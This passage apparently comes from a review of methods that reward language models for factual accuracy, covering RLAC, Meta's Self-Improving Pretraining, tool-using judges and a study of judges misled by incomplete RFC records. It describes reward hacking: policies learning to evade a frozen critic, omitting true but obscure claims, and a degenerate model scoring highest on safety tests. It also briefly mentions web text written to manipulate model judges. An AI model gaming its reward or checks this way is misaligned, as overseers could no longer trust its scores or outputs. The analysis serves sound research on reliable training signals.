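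To find out how much RLAC depends on its parts, the researchers replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones in one run and stopped the critic from learning in another. The policy was Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
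| Full method | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training against the frozen critic produced the highest precision, partly because the policy said less. The policy had also learned to avoid what that critic checked for. Late in training, only about 19% of the claims the frozen critic flagged as false were actually false, about the same as picking claims at random from these biographies. For the critic that kept learning, the figure was still about 40%. The same thing happened in a parallel experiment on code, where the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42% to 34% in a few rounds, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%.

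Random verdicts are an unrealistic test because they contain no information, whereas real checkers make systematic errors. RLAC may be unusually sensitive to checkers that reject true claims. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects one true claim in 20. A biography with 30 true claims would still score about 0.95 for precision. But the chance that the checker would reject at least one of the 30 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the critic earns its reward by finding that claim. The critic would learn to seek out obscure truths that Wikipedia doesn't confirm, and the policy would learn to leave them out. This problem is plausible because VeriScore often rejects claims that web evidence supports, but Wu and colleagues didn't test for it.

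The opposite error, accepting a false claim, helps the policy. If the checker accepts a popular myth as true, the critic gets no reward for flagging it, no matter how often the policy repeats it.

An answer may also contain nothing to check. The Wadud biography ends by calling its subject "an influential figure in interfaith dialogue", which is hard to prove false. Under RLAC's rules, a claim that the checker can't process counts against the critic, so a biography made up of such sentences would pass. The reward doesn't directly depend on detail, but the number of supported claims still rose in the full method, perhaps because the prompt fixed the number of sentences and the critic kept finding new errors. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to writing stories, although most of what matters in a story has no external check that could confirm the critic's objections.

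### Using the rest of the document as evidence

For any passage in a pretraining corpus, the text the author wrote next can serve as a reference. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) gives this text to a judge as evidence. The method, which Meta first released in January 2026 as Self-Improving Pretraining, adds judges to pretraining, which normally doesn't use them.

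The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already been through ordinary pretraining. Given the beginning of a document, it generated 16 versions of the next 128 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B scored them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest-scoring one.

For factuality, the judge sees the document so far, the human author's continuation and the policy's continuation. The instructions tell it to assume that the human text is accurate and to treat it as the main reference, but they also allow it to use general knowledge. It then chooses one of three labels:

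- No hallucination earns 1.
- Possible hallucination, such as a minor invented term, earns 0.5.
- Definite hallucination, meaning a clear error or a contradiction of the human text or known facts, earns 0.

The instructions tell the judge to ignore style and not to penalize plausible content for being off-topic. A second prompt, for quality, gives the judge two continuations without the human-written one. The judge picks the more coherent continuation or, if both are coherent, the one that is more factual and otherwise better. A continuation's quality score is the share of these comparisons it wins, and the reward is the sum of the two scores.

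Suppose one continuation wins 12 of its 15 comparisons but contains a definite error, while another wins 6 and contains none. The first scores 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 and the second scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. With equal weights, a continuation with a definite error can at best tie with an error-free one, which happens only if it wins every comparison and the other wins none.

### What happened to the unrewarded criteria

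Tan and colleagues also trained the policy for quality alone and for quality with safety, then tested every version on all three. Quality is the percentage of comparisons each version won against the starting model, and the other two columns are averages over several tests.

| Training | Quality | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary pretraining on filtered text | 49.0 | 44.0 | 76.9 |
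| Quality rewarded | 86.3 | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Quality and factuality rewarded | 84.0 | 57.6 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary pretraining on less filtered text | 54.5 | 40.8 | 75.5 |
| Quality and safety rewarded | 73.6 | 38.0 | 91.1 |

Rewarding quality barely changed factuality, even though the quality judge was prompted to prefer the more factual of two coherent continuations. Factuality rose only when it was scored separately, and adding that score reduced quality by just 2.3 points. But the factuality judge also had the human continuation as a reference, which the quality judge did not, so the improvement could come from the extra weight on factuality, the evidence, or both. A run with a separate factuality score and no reference would have separated the two effects.

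Safety improved by about eight points in both runs that didn't reward it, so it seems to have benefited from better writing. Factuality, however, was 2.8 points lower in the run that rewarded safety than after ordinary pretraining on the same kind of text. The difference is small, and that run also used a different judge, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Tan and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants both safety and factuality has to reward both.

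A policy could easily score well if only safety were measured. In one variant, the researchers trained the policy on its own unscored output, and its responses collapsed into meaningless strings of words or symbols. That variant scored 99.5 on the safety tests, the highest of any version in that comparison.

The factuality average is harder to trust than it looks in the table because GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied the reward, also graded most of these tests. The much more knowledgeable Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.3 on the same measure, well below the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the average evidently reflects something besides knowledge. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA is better evidence because no judge grades the answers. The trained policy's score there rose from 22.4 to 27.7 under one scoring rule and from 35.9 to 42.5 under another, while ordinary pretraining raised neither score.

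### How much the human text helped the judge

Tan and colleagues tried the judging prompts on 200 documents, with and without the human continuation. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B marked 21% of the human-written passages as definite hallucinations, using the prompt that the researchers later chose for training. GPT-4o marked 2%. Some human-written web text is false, but the gap between the judges suggests that GPT-OSS-120B was rejecting many statements only because it didn't recognize them.

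Based partly on their own reading, the researchers report that judges graded the policy's text better when they could see the human continuation. Agreement with GPT-4o gives this mixed support. Averaged over several prompts, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with GPT-4o 37% of the time without the continuation and 55% with it, while GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers chose, went only from 72% to 73%. These figures don't measure how often any of the judges was right, because GPT-4o can also be wrong.

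The reference can also be a poor basis for judging accuracy. If an article is cut off just before it names the winner of an election, the policy may lack the information to name the winner, and the judge will mark a wrong guess as a contradiction. The safest continuation therefore avoids the name. If the original author named the wrong winner, the judge is instructed to treat that name as correct, though information from its training may override the instruction.

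### What a check costs

The papers on these methods count calls to models and tools, not money. The table shows roughly how much work each method does for one scored answer, with VeriScore for comparison.

| Method | Text scored | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 14 sentences | 37 model calls and 23 searches |
| FactTune-FS | 8 sentences | About 30 checks, plus extracting the claims |
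| RLAC | 8 sentences | 4 claims named by the critic and up to 4 checks |
| Self-Improving Pretraining | 128 tokens | 1 factuality verdict and a share in 15 comparisons |

These units aren't interchangeable, because RLAC's critic has 4 or 8 billion parameters and Meta's judge has 120 billion. Most of the judging in Meta's method is for quality, because 16 continuations make 120 pairs to compare but need only 16 factuality verdicts.

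The researchers tried reducing the number of comparisons by having the judge compare each continuation only with the human one. With eight continuations, this takes 8 comparisons instead of 28. The policy's win rate for quality dropped from 83.1% to 64.2%, but its factuality average fell only from 56.9 to 55.7. The small drop in factuality makes sense because the factuality verdicts hadn't changed. This suggests that a developer who cares mainly about accuracy could use far fewer comparisons.

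### Judges that decide what to look up

RLAC's checker always consults Wikipedia, and Meta's judge always gets the same kind of reference. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that instead choose their own evidence, by running code, searching the web or inspecting files before giving a verdict. A judge needs this ability when its verdict depends on information outside the text, for example when it has to check a drug dose against current prescribing information.

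Such judges differ in how they decide to use a tool. Some follow fixed rules, such as sending every math answer to a program. Others answer from memory by default and search only if their evidence looks thin. This saves money, but a judge that confidently misremembers a fact won't look it up. More elaborate judges use the result of one search to choose the next, or run new tests of their own.

Tools don't always make a judge better. You et al. compared five judges that use tools to check answers with three that only reason, on three benchmarks. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 83.7, almost ten points above the best reasoning-only judge, but the other four tool-using judges scored below all three reasoning-only judges. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, TIR-Judge scored 60.8 and the reasoning-only judges scored between 64.3 and 67.5, since running code is little help in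 recalling facts.

The comparison mixes judges built on different base models, so it can't isolate the effect of tools. You et al. also point out that these benchmarks mostly test preferences between fixed answers and only partly measure the value of seeking evidence. A fairer test would use claims that no judge could know from memory, as the solar cell questions did.

A judge that searches for evidence may look up the wrong claim, find a weak source or misread a good one, and its verdict will still appear well supported. A web page can also contain text written to manipulate any model that reads it. Each extra step takes time, which You and colleagues list as a limit on using such judges in reinforcement learning. They also warn that training on the verdicts may reinforce a judge's systematic errors. Giving the judge evidence doesn't remove that risk if the evidence is the source of the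 errors.

### When the record has gaps

Official records are often incomplete, and judges may treat a missing record as evidence. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the internet works. New RFCs often replace old ones, so an answer that describes an RFC correctly can still be wrong because that RFC is out of date.

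The researchers picked 48 cases in which one RFC had replaced another and wrote an answer for each that cited the old one. The judge saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other. In some conditions it also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge explained that a newer document had replaced the one cited.

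With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated answers. The record also reduced false alarms on 48 correct answers that cited an RFC which a later one had updated but not replaced. Without the record, each judge wrongly objected to between 6 and 9 of these answers. With it, three judges objected to none and Claude Opus 4.5 objected to four.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 outdated answers each judge caught for each way of presenting this incomplete record.

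| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labeled an unverified note | With a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. Deleting a different random half gave the same result. The statement "no replacement recorded" was true, but the judges still made far fewer catches than they did without a record. In most of the misses, the judge raised no objection. When the researchers added a way to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 answers, so it had apparently noticed many of the conflicts. The other judges each used it at most three times.

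Judges overrode the reference more readily when Lee and colleagues swapped answer keys, but mainly on facts they seemed to have learned well. Few models are likely to have reliably learned which internet standard replaced which, so the judges in the RFC test had little reason to override the record. These judges are also newer, so they may follow references more closely.

Warning the judges about gaps in the record restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back the false alarms. GPT-5.5 objected to eight of the documents that had merely been updated and Gemini to six, the same numbers as with no record, although the record was correct about all of them. The warning seems to have made these two judges ignore the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

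Shah and colleagues did not train a policy, but one trained with a judge like Gemini and an incomplete record would earn full reward for citing an outdated document almost every time the record had a gap. The policy could learn to favor older documents in the areas that the record covers worst.

Search and records therefore help most when the judge lacks the fact and the source reliably has it, as with Wikipedia and well-known people or a complete list of RFCs. If the source omits the fact or is out of date, the judge's verdicts have the same gaps, as happened when Amatya and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia alone. The judge may also miss errors that it would have caught without the source.

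One remedy is to separate the two checks. A simple program can look up the cited RFC in the record while the judge reads the texts without seeing the record, and a flag from either one counts against the answer. Based on the figures above, the program would catch the 24 outdated answers whose replacements were still listed, and Gemini would catch 23 of the other 24, for a total of 47 out of 48, compared with 25 when Gemini had the incomplete record in its prompt. For Gemma, the total would rise from 23 to 37. The judges would still raise false alarms about updated documents, which would penalize some correct answers in training.
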